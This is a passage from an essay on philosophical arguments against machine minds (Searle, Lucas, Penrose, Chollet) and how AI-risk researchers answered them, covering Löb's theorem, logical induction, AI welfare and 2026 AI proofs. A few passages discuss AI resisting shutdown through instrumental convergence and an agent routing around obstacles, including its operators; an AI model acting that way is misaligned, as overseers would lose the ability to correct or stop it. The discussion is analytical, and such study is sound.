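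The robot reply, from Yale, is close to the embodiment thesis. Its proponents argued that a computer inside a robot with a camera and arms could connect the word "hamburger" with actual hamburgers, which would ground the word. Searle rightly pointed out that anyone who argues this has already given up strong AI, because they are adding contact with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this, and they all look like squiggles to him. This argument has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, because it is about the man, while the robot reply was about the robot.

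Another reply imagines a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaced the program with a man opening and closing valves on a huge set of water pipes, and denied that the man and the pipes together understood anything. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. But a computer simulation of a pocket calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about which of these cases understanding resembles.

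The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought the argument might not apply to neural networks. Searle replied by replacing the room with a gym full of people who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in the network. One man working step by step could do the same calculation, so if he wouldn't understand Chinese by doing it, neither would the gym. The Churchlands suggested that a big enough gym might develop mental features that none of the people in it has. Searle accepted that this was possible but denied that computation would be the reason. The move from hand-written rules to learning, which undermined several of Dreyfus's forecasts, therefore makes no difference to Searle's argument.

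The journal that published Searle's Chinese Room argument printed 26 commentaries with it, and objections continued for years. When Searle used the argument again in a 1999 book review, Hans Moravec replied to the editor. His *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999) described a chasm between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the new sciences of mind. But engineers could continue their work whichever side was right, because Searle did not object to weak AI.

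### Defining intelligence by what it can do

Armstrong and colleagues observe that Searle was clear that the room sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. Risk researchers used this point by defining intelligence in terms of performance. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". The definition leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious and whether it is made of computer chips or cultured brain tissue. In *Consciousness*, Vinding quotes it as an example of how people discussing superintelligence often treat consciousness as an open or even irrelevant question.

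Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, addressed Searle more explicitly. The paper examines a three-step argument that there will be human-level AI, then AI more intelligent than any human, and then AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. One argument for the first step is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely on another machine, and that the result will be AI. Searle and another philosopher, Ned Block, object to the last claim because they hold that an emulation could behave like a person without having a mind.

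David Chalmers thinks critics like Searle are wrong, and that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have a mind. But "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" doesn't rely on this. He stipulates, for the sake of argument, that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, measured by a system's physical outputs. Machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

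The Open Philanthropy Project took the same approach when investigating how soon advanced AI might arrive. Muehlhauser wrote in 2016 that the project was mostly interested in "what machines can do, not how they do it". The proposed standard for human-level AI covers 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In each, the machine must do at least as well as the median paid worker after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. A fast enough Chinese Room could meet that standard for any job that people do entirely in writing.

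Defining superintelligence by its behaviour is a fair reply to Searle, who had already granted that a machine could behave that way. It would not answer someone who denied this, because defining a superintelligence does not show that anybody can build one.

### Searle reviews *Superintelligence*

In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so there was no real danger of their rising up and killing us by themselves. He accepted that a computer can fly an aeroplane without consciousness, but he thought a machine could destroy us out of malice only if the malice were real, which would require consciousness. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarises Searle as saying that computers, like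 fire and nuclear reactions, are dangerous only when people misuse them.

Searle's example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle thought Kasparov could play chess only because he was conscious of playing it, and of details such as a knight threatening his queen. Searle concluded that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was conscious of nothing.

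Even if Searle was right about that, Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. A typical chess program lists its legal moves, works out how the opponent might respond, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the best one. If a knight attacks its queen, the positions in which it loses the queen get low scores, so it usually moves the queen away. The program doesn't have to want anything to do this. MIRI asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care more about which moves Deep Blue was likely to make than about the correct definition of "chess player".

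As MIRI also told Brooks, Bostrom had not predicted malice. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a well-meaning team that mistakenly builds a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It starts turning the earth into paperclip factories, though not out of hatred. *Superintelligence* also calls its own definition "noncommittal regarding qualia" (conscious experience). In a footnote, Bostrom disagrees with Searle by name about whether a machine could have true intentionality, but adds that the matter seems irrelevant to the book. MIRI notes that Searle's review mentions neither passage. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, says Searle "has this backwards", because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour.

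Software without motives has already done expensive damage. In 2012 faulty trading programs at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Searle could fairly call that a human error, but Bostrom was worried about human error in a far more capable system. Searle said it was easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they recognised. Such robots wouldn't need minds to be deadly, and if someone can build them on purpose, somebody might build something nearly as bad by accident.

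### What Searle could still say

Deep Blue could beat people at chess without wanting to, but it did nothing to stop them from switching it off, which makes it an awkward example for Searle's opponents. Its "goal" of winning is a convenient description of how it chose moves, and doesn't help us predict what it would do outside chess.

Searle held that any purposes a computer program seems to have belong to the people who build and use it. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that have goals. If a machine's goal is only an observer's way of describing it, that claim isn't enough to predict that the machine will resist being shut down. Anyone who predicts this also has to show that the machine behaves as if it had the same goal in many different situations, including ones its designers never considered.

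This is a reasonable demand, and chess programs do not meet it, but people can test for it by watching behaviour. If an AI agent finds a way round each new obstacle to the same result, its operators have reason to worry about what it will do if they become an obstacle, even if they don't know whether it is conscious.

Searle's defenders could also argue that some abilities require consciousness. Searle wrote in the review that anyone trying to build an artificial brain should care about "the inner mental processes, not the external behavior". Perhaps people plan and adapt so well only because they are conscious, in which case an unconscious machine would eventually reach a limit. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness is for.

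That would be a much better objection to the risk argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the Chinese Room, where a process with no understanding of Chinese gives perfect answers. It also might not be reassuring for long, because Searle accepted that engineers might one day build devices with the causal powers of a brain. By his own account, such a machine could have real motives, and some of them could be malicious.

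### Did the room predict anything?

Armstrong and colleagues included the Chinese Room among the famous AI predictions they examined, although Searle had presented it as a purely philosophical point. They extracted three testable claims, but admitted that these came from the arguments and intuitions surrounding the thought experiment and that the thought experiment alone could not produce any.

| Extracted prediction | Their verdict in 2014 | Is it Searle's? |
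|---|---|---|
| Understanding the gap between syntax and semantics may help people design better AI | Correct | Only loosely |
| Symbolic AI researchers wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed | Correct | The first half is |
| A project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does | Too early to judge | No |

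Searle did mock John McCarthy for writing that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs, which supports part of the second claim. But the claim's forecast that symbolic AI would fail fits Dreyfus much better, because Searle imagined programmers improving a program like Schank's until its answers were perfect. Armstrong and colleagues cite the field's move away from symbolic AI as evidence for the first two claims, but the move doesn't show that a better understanding of meaning helped researchers change their methods.

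To get the third claim, they had to assume that understanding is harder to fake than to have. This assumption is plausible and makes the claim testable, but Searle never made it. Since 2014, language models have come to converse fluently on ordinary digital chips, which is evidence against the prediction. It is not evidence against the Chinese Room, which allowed for fluent machines from the start and is therefore nearly useless for forecasting.

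### AI welfare

Whether a machine is conscious matters a great deal to how people should treat it. MIRI made this point in its reply to Searle, arguing that you can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether it is conscious, but you can't work out what you owe the bear without knowing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had likewise asked, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, how to tell whether an AI has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake.

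In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a way to investigate whether AI systems are conscious. From each of several scientific theories of consciousness, they derived "indicator properties" that researchers can look for in a system's design. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once through a workspace of limited capacity, so researchers can check whether an AI system has anything similar. The report listed 14 indicators. It found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators.

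The method examines a system's internal workings because a language model trained on human writing can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Searle would have approved of that, but he spent decades attacking the report's working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness. If he was right, a program could have all 14 indicators without being conscious.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. It asked AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Chalmers, who had set Searle's objection aside in 2010, was a co-author. The two positions are consistent because the earlier paper was about how superintelligent machines would affect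 the world, while the later one is about how people might treat AI systems.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth is much closer to Searle. His article *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had published the Chinese Room 45 years earlier, and its title uses Searle's own name for his view, "biological naturalism". Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. The same software can run on different hardware, but what a brain does can't be cleanly separated from what it is made of. Brain cells also have to maintain themselves, and Seth connects basic feelings with the regulation of a living body. His account suggests what Searle's unspecified "causal powers" might be, though it remains a hypothesis. Searle died in September 2025 (Quillette, 2025).

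AI companies have started to consider both kinds of argument. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to think and behave. The constitution treats the models' moral status as an open question. Its reasons for doubt include that the models differ from living creatures in what they are made of and in how they relate to a body and to survival.

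Most of this thinking seems to have developed independently rather than through late adoption of Searle's ideas. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI came to the question through ethics while rejecting Searle's conclusion or calling it irrelevant to the danger. Butlin and colleagues start from an assumption he denied. Seth did adopt Searle's position and his name for it, but he came to it from the science of consciousness rather than from work on AI risk.

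## Gödel's theorem as an argument against machine minds

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that nobody could build a machine that answered every question as well as a person would, a possibility Searle was willing to imagine two decades later. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to claim that for every computer there is a truth of arithmetic that it cannot establish but a human mind can. The physicist Roger Penrose later brought the argument to a wide audience. AI risk researchers have used the same mathematics to study whether a machine could trust its own reasoning.

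### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of starting assumptions, called axioms, with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A computer can check a proof in such a system without understanding it, by confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. In the 1920s some leading mathematicians hoped to find one system of this kind that could settle every mathematical question. Kurt Gödel, an Austrian logician, proved at the age of 25 that they never would. There can be no mathematical "theory of everything", as Wolchover (2026) puts it in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*

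Gödel gave every statement and every proof in a formal system a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. The claim that a list of lines proves a statement then becomes a claim about two numbers, like "17 divides 68". So a statement of arithmetic can also be a statement about what the system can prove.

He used this to construct a statement, now called the system's Gödel sentence or G, which amounts to "G has no proof in this system". Suppose the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite. If it proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which is the opposite of G. The system therefore does not prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

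Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, a true statement of arithmetic that the system cannot prove. Adding this sentence as a new axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

Gödel's second theorem says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The reasoning above shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that much itself. If it could also prove that it was consistent, it could combine the two results and prove G, which it can't.

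### Lucas's argument

Lucas's argument has four steps:

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, so the truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do arithmetic, the machine can't produce its Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human mind can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the mind is not that machine. The same goes for any other machine.

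Turing had answered an argument like this in 1950. He pointed out that people make mistakes too, and that defeating one machine does not mean "triumphing simultaneously over *all* machines". Lucas replied that he was not holding a contest. He described a game in which a person who thinks the mind is a machine has to name the machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do. Naming a cleverer machine doesn't help, because it will also have a Gödel sentence.

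This is a fair reply to the remark about triumphs, but Lucas's argument works only if he knows that the machine is consistent. Otherwise he can say only "if this machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true", and the machine can prove that too. A mathematician may be entitled to assert that a system with a dozen axioms is consistent. But a machine that matched a human mind might be a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody could tell from reading them that it would never contradict itself.

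Lucas saw the difficulty. If the machine is a model of his mind, he thought, then it is consistent provided that he is, so he needs to know only that his own reasoning is consistent. Most of the dispute is about this step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. Standard logic allows one to prove anything from a contradiction, but sane people do not say just anything. He added that people can, in a sense, decide to be consistent, by resolving to remove any contradiction they find.

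But resolving to remove contradictions is different from knowing that there are none. In 1902 the logician Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work that derived arithmetic from principles he thought secure, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction. Frege was a careful reasoner, yet he had been wrong about his own system for years. Lucas mentions that this early set theory turned out to be inconsistent, and admits that ordinary arithmetic conceivably could too.

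In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley turned Lucas's argument against Lucas himself with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this hardly shows that their minds are of a different kind from his.

Gödel himself was more cautious. As the philosopher Peter Koellner explains, Gödel thought his theorems supported only the conclusion that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths the human mind can never prove. Lucas needed a reason to reject the second possibility.

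Even if Lucas was right, machines could still be dangerous, and Carlsmith's version of the risk argument would not be affected. Lucas accepted that engineers could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of intelligent behaviour, and that a machine might be much better than people at nearly everything. He called the Gödel question it could not answer "niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a sufficiently complicated machine might one day answer its Gödel question correctly, in which case he would say that its makers had created a mind and it was no longer a machine.

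### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), claiming that computation cannot fully account for human thought (Tieszen 2009, *Penrose on Minds and Machines*). He made the case more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two separate arguments in that book. Both use the idea of a *sound* system, which proves only true statements.

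One of them is about inspecting the system:

1. No system that people can know to be sound captures all their mathematical reasoning.
2. If a sound system F did capture it, people could know that F was sound, because they could see that each of its axioms was true and each of its rules valid.
3. So no sound system captures human mathematical reasoning.

Chalmers agreed with the first line and was willing to assume that human reasoning is basically sound, but he rejected the second. F might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert such a program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program, and nobody could tell by looking that they were valid. People also can't discover by introspection which system they are. They might find out by studying brains, but they would then be using information that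 F lacks, and F with extra information can prove things that F alone can't.

Penrose's other argument does not require anyone to inspect F:

1. Suppose that F captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an assumption.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
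5. But I have just worked it out from the assumption that I am F, and F′ should contain everything I can work out from that assumption.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than anything in Lucas and saw no quick refutation. He eventually traced the problem to the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's critics, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that this claim leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines.

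A perfectly logical thinker who is certain of being consistent becomes inconsistent by reasoning about the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". The thinker reasons, "If I believed that sentence, I would also believe that I believed it, which is the opposite of what it claims, so I would be inconsistent. But I am consistent, so I don't believe it." That conclusion is the sentence itself, so the thinker now believes it and is inconsistent. The same would happen to a thinker with an immaterial soul, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument is no evidence that people aren't computers.

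Penrose (1996) replied to nine commentators and complained that only Chalmers had addressed this argument. He answered that people can trust their own reasoning if they limit that trust to one kind of statement, such as "this computation will never stop". He imagined a being that judges only statements of that kind and is always right about them. It can believe in its own soundness without contradiction because the sentence Chalmers used to create the contradiction is about belief, which the being never has to judge.

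This blocks the paradox as Chalmers stated it. But Penrose stipulated that his imaginary being was always right, and mathematicians have no such guarantee. He wrote that the whole point of methods of proof is to "instil belief", but Frege's methods instilled belief in him too, and his system turned out to be inconsistent. The argument's fifth step also still seems to have a problem, because the mathematician vouches for F′ using reasoning that F′ is supposed to contain.

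Penrose concluded that the brain must use physics that no computer can simulate, and suggested a quantum process in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, took Penrose's two books to mean that nobody can build an artificial mind without new physics, and did not object to new physics itself. Chalmers asked why quantum processes in microtubules should produce consciousness any more than computation does. Some logicians still criticize the argument. Wesley Wrigley of the London School of Economics, for example, denies in *Gödel and the nature of the mind* that Gödel's theorems rule out a computer with a mind.

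### Real programs and ideal ones

Armstrong and colleagues also examined Lucas's argument in their study of AI predictions, and found that he tacitly treats a real program as logically omniscient, meaning that it has already worked out everything that follows from what it accepts. An inconsistent reasoner of that kind would believe everything, including that 0 = 1. People contradict themselves fairly often without concluding that 0 = 1, and a real program can do the same, because neither draws every possible conclusion.

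The rules that a computer's circuits follow are different from the statements that the computer prints. A weather program can do all its arithmetic correctly and still forecast sunshine on a day when it rains, because the forecast is not a theorem. Similarly, Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a language model from printing "this Gödel sentence is true", even if the sentence is about the model. The theorem limits machines that assert only what they can prove from consistent axioms. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

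Lucas had considered machines that make mistakes. He thought one could ignore the mistakes, as one ignores a person's slips, and apply Gödel's theorem to how the machine normally works. But if one ignores the mistakes of both, Lucas is comparing an ideal machine with an ideal person, and he has to show that the ideal person's reasoning is consistent, which is the disputed step in his argument.

Armstrong and colleagues noted that Lucas's conclusion is hard to test because it puts no limit on how well a machine performs. They suggested replacing it with a weaker prediction, that self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs.

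Others concerned with AI risk have mostly set the argument aside. Tomasik (2014), in *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, drafted some answers, then decided they missed the point because the argument was more confusing than it first seemed. The podcast episode *Roger Penrose is WRONG about Gödel's Theorem and AI Consciousness* (2025), from the AI risk show Doom Debates, treats Penrose's view as "totally implausible" but discusses it for an hour and a half.

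### A machine that must trust its successor

Researchers at MIRI had found a problem of this kind, at least in theory, before Armstrong and colleagues published their weaker prediction. The problem comes from Löb's theorem, which Chalmers adapted.

Löb proved in 1955 that if a formal system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. Logicians write □P for "the system proves P", so in symbols:

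If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. This is surprising because one would expect a sound reasoner to accept that principle for every statement, including those it can't settle. Gödel's second theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". Proving "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system is consistent, and any system that did so would also prove that 0 = 1.

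Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explored what this means for self-improving machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Imagine a program, A, that controls the gates of a dam. It opens a gate only if it has proved from its axioms that this won't flood the village below. Engineers offer it a replacement, B, which has the same axioms and the same rule but is a thousand times faster. A will install B only if it can prove that B is safe. It might reason as follows:

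1. B will open gate 7 only if B has proved that opening gate 7 is safe. (A can prove this by reading B's code.)
2. If B has proved that opening gate 7 is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. So if B opens gate 7, the village will be fine.

The problem is the second line. B's proofs use the same axioms as A's, so that line has the form □P → P, and A can prove it only if it can already prove that opening gate 7 is safe. A would have to check each of B's decisions in advance, which makes a faster replacement pointless. A person would probably say that anyone who trusts A should trust B, because B reasons just as A does, but A cannot reach that conclusion.

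One way around the obstacle is to give A an extra axiom that everything provable from B's axioms is true. B must then have weaker axioms than A. If A starts with ten such axioms, B has nine and B's successor has eight, so after ten replacements none are left and the last agent cannot trust a successor in this way. Demski and Garrabrant later listed the obstacle among the problems of embedded agency.

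Lucas thought that people can vouch for their own reasoning, and inferred that they are not machines. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how to design a machine that could vouch for its own. Their agent refuses to act until it has a proof. No real program does this, so the agent is open to the same objection as Lucas's machine. The usual defence is that proof makes a clean test case, and that people who can't explain how even this simple agent could trust a successor don't understand self-improvement well enough to rely on it. This defence gives a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that actual AI systems will have trouble approving their successors.

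Löb's theorem can also make cooperation easier. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and others studied pairs of programs that can read each other's code and must choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Their code then guarantees that if a proof exists that both cooperate, both will cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so the programs find it and cooperate rather than wait for each other forever.

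### Probabilities for statements nobody has proved

People often have sensible opinions about mathematical statements they can't prove. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of pi, the chance that it is a 7 seems to be about one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this estimate because it assumes logical omniscience. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so an ideal reasoner should already give 7 a probability of 0 or 1.

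In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI described an algorithm that gives such statements reasonable probabilities. It runs an imaginary market where each statement has a contract that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the contract's price is the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs, and the market eventually includes every strategy that a reasonably fast program could follow. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

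If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for one digit of pi after another, a trader could sell every contract and pay out $1 about one time in ten, making an average profit of 20 cents a contract forever. The algorithm doesn't allow such endless profit, so the price must settle near 10 cents, unless the digits have some pattern that a fast program can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm also comes to trust its own future probabilities, roughly as a person trusts what they will think after further study. This avoids part of the Löbian obstacle by replacing proof with confidence. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

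In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. The team doing this mathematical work left MIRI later that year, and some of its members continued elsewhere. By 2026 the most capable AI systems were learned networks, which do not choose actions by proving theorems about them. The work on Löb's theorem still contributes to the theory of ideal agents, but companies have not built their systems on it.

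Some researchers draw a more direct conclusion about safety from Turing's theorem on the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Lucas (2003) admitted in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that this theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies more naturally to machines. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that, because of Turing's result, no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI system will harm people. Engineers may still be able to verify a particular system, especially one they designed to be easy to check.

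### The AI proofs of 2026

In December 2020 Penrose was still sceptical about AI. *Roger Penrose's singular mind* (Fink, 2020) reports that he doubted the "technological singularity" would ever happen and was more worried that people would believe machines "actually understand things". He gave examples of symmetrical chess positions that people can recognise as certain draws and computers can't. Fink took this to mean that machines were unlikely to surprise anyone with original insights.

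In 2026 AI systems repeatedly solved open mathematical problems. A language model solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years. According to Physics World, they had all started from Erdős's probabilistic framing, while the model took another route and needed less than a page. In May an AI system disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years. After OpenAI solved ten more problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the results extraordinarily impressive but pointed out that the famous ones were counterexamples rather than theorems (The Next Web, *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*).

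Sceptics could not rely on that distinction for long. Many mathematicians considered the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, the most important open problem in their subject. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. Alpöge said Claude needed guidance on the approach but was far ahead by the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day.

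This refutes the claim that machines can't do creative mathematics, but it does not refute Lucas or Penrose, because neither said that any particular theorem was beyond a machine. Lean is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, even though the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be provable in it.

The result is still awkward for Penrose. Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program searching for a counterexample will never stop. Penrose limited his argument to statements of this kind in 1996. A machine has now helped to settle the most famous of them, after people had failed for more than 160 years. Penrose can reply that no machine could settle every such statement that people could. But this reply assumes that people know their own reasoning to be sound, and no number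 of AI proofs will show whether they do.

A response from Penrose to the proof is hard to find. In *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, he explains why he thinks consciousness goes beyond computable physics. A physics foundation posted this conversation two weeks before the proof appeared, but he had recorded it in 2024. In *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, ejhong, a blogger sympathetic to taking Penrose seriously, asked several AI models what Penrose might still say requires understanding. One model's list began with recognising Gödel sentences and went on to inventing a new mathematical framework, as Georg Cantor and Gödel had done. Inventing a framework would be a good test of ability, but it is not part of Penrose's argument from Gödel, and a machine could pass the test without affecting that argument.

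Other critics focus on what proofs are for rather than what machines can prove. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something mathematicians can share and understand, and that the AI proofs have not met that standard. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, had already called theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematics and argued that its real product is human understanding. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), worried that his colleagues could lose their direct experience of understanding mathematics.

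These are reasonable worries about what mathematicians stand to lose, and they would apply even if the machines understood everything. They may also be partly temporary. Five days after the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 76,000-line version appeared. That is still a lot to read, but it is less than half a percent of the original's length.

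## François Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, the French AI engineer who created Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, published "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" in 2017 while working at Google. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, he didn't claim that some mathematical truths would always be out of a machine's reach. He accepted that people would one day build AI more intelligent than any individual, but denied that this AI would then quickly build something far more intelligent than itself. His reasons have a lot in common with Suchman's and Brooks's, but this time someone in the AI risk community answered them almost line by line.

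### The brain as one part of a system

Chollet thought a brain was only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and their culture. According to him, people who expect an intelligence explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that can become more and more intelligent while everything around it stays the same. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does little for output if the rest of the factory can't keep up.

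Chollet suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with reflexes for grasping hands and for eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up without human company never properly learn to speak. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably knew one language of fewer than 5,000 words and could not read. People with very high IQs today do not take over the world. Chollet concluded that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, tools and institutions. He argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI alone, and he saw no reason why that AI could build a better one alone.

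He also argued that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Robots help make better robots, and an empire can use the land it conquers to raise a bigger army. Sooner or later some other part of the system becomes a bottleneck, or rivals push back. Science uses its discoveries to make more discoveries, yet he thought it advanced at a steady rate. By his estimate, physicists achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, when there were far more of them.

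Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017). He aimed only to show that Chollet's arguments were bad, not that an intelligence explosion would happen.

### No free lunch

Chollet's most sweeping claim was that general intelligence does not exist. In support, he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. Under the theorem, all problem-solving methods do equally well on average across every possible problem, so none beats random guessing.

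To see why, suppose you watch two flips of a coin and have to predict the third. Of the eight possible sequences of three flips, two start with two heads. One of those ends in heads and the other in tails, so a method that predicts more of the same is right about one and wrong about the other. The same is true of every other opening and every other method, so any method gets exactly four of the eight sequences right.

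This matters only if all the sequences are equally likely. Yudkowsky's example of a method that does well in a more orderly world is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip this probability of landing heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

It follows from assuming the coin has some fixed bias and that, before the first flip, every possible bias is equally likely. It amounts to pretending you saw one head and one tail before you started. With no flips yet, the probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about two thirds.

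If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, someone who knows this can predict 73% from the start. Someone using Laplace's rule starts at 50%, but reaches 10/14, or 71%, if nine of the first twelve flips are heads, and 72.8% if 146 of the first 200 are. They have lost very little by starting out ignorant, and the rule would have worked just as well for a coin that landed heads 7% of the time.

If every sequence is equally likely, the rule predicts no better than chance. After a thousand heads in a row, someone using it would be 99.9% sure of another, but they would be wrong half the time. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world, though, so it is no reason to think that machines have a limit that people don't have. In the real world, an electron has the same charge on the Moon as on Earth. Because of such regularities, people can work on the Moon even though evolution never prepared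 them for it.

Some methods can also learn more kinds of pattern than others. If a coin keeps landing heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-in-three chance, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer could run it, but it shows that a method can exceed the human level, and the theorem gives no reason why a real machine couldn't do so to some extent.

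Yudkowsky has the better argument on this point. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist whom he quotes, called the theorem trivial, and commenters in the LessWrong thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* also rejected Chollet's argument. One wrote that a superintelligence only has to outperform people in this universe. Chollet was right that human intelligence is adapted to a limited range of problems, but that range includes building nuclear weapons and landing on the Moon. A machine with a similar range and more ability within it would be enough for the risk argument.

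### Octopuses, geniuses and Go

Yudkowsky did not find Chollet's octopus example very convincing. He argued that even if the part of the brain that controls movement could never adapt to eight arms, a person at a console could learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot, as people learn to fly aeroplanes. An AI, he suggested, might need three days to master a new body. In his view, Chollet had shown that a mind needs some experience of its situation, but not that it needs so much that progress would be slow.

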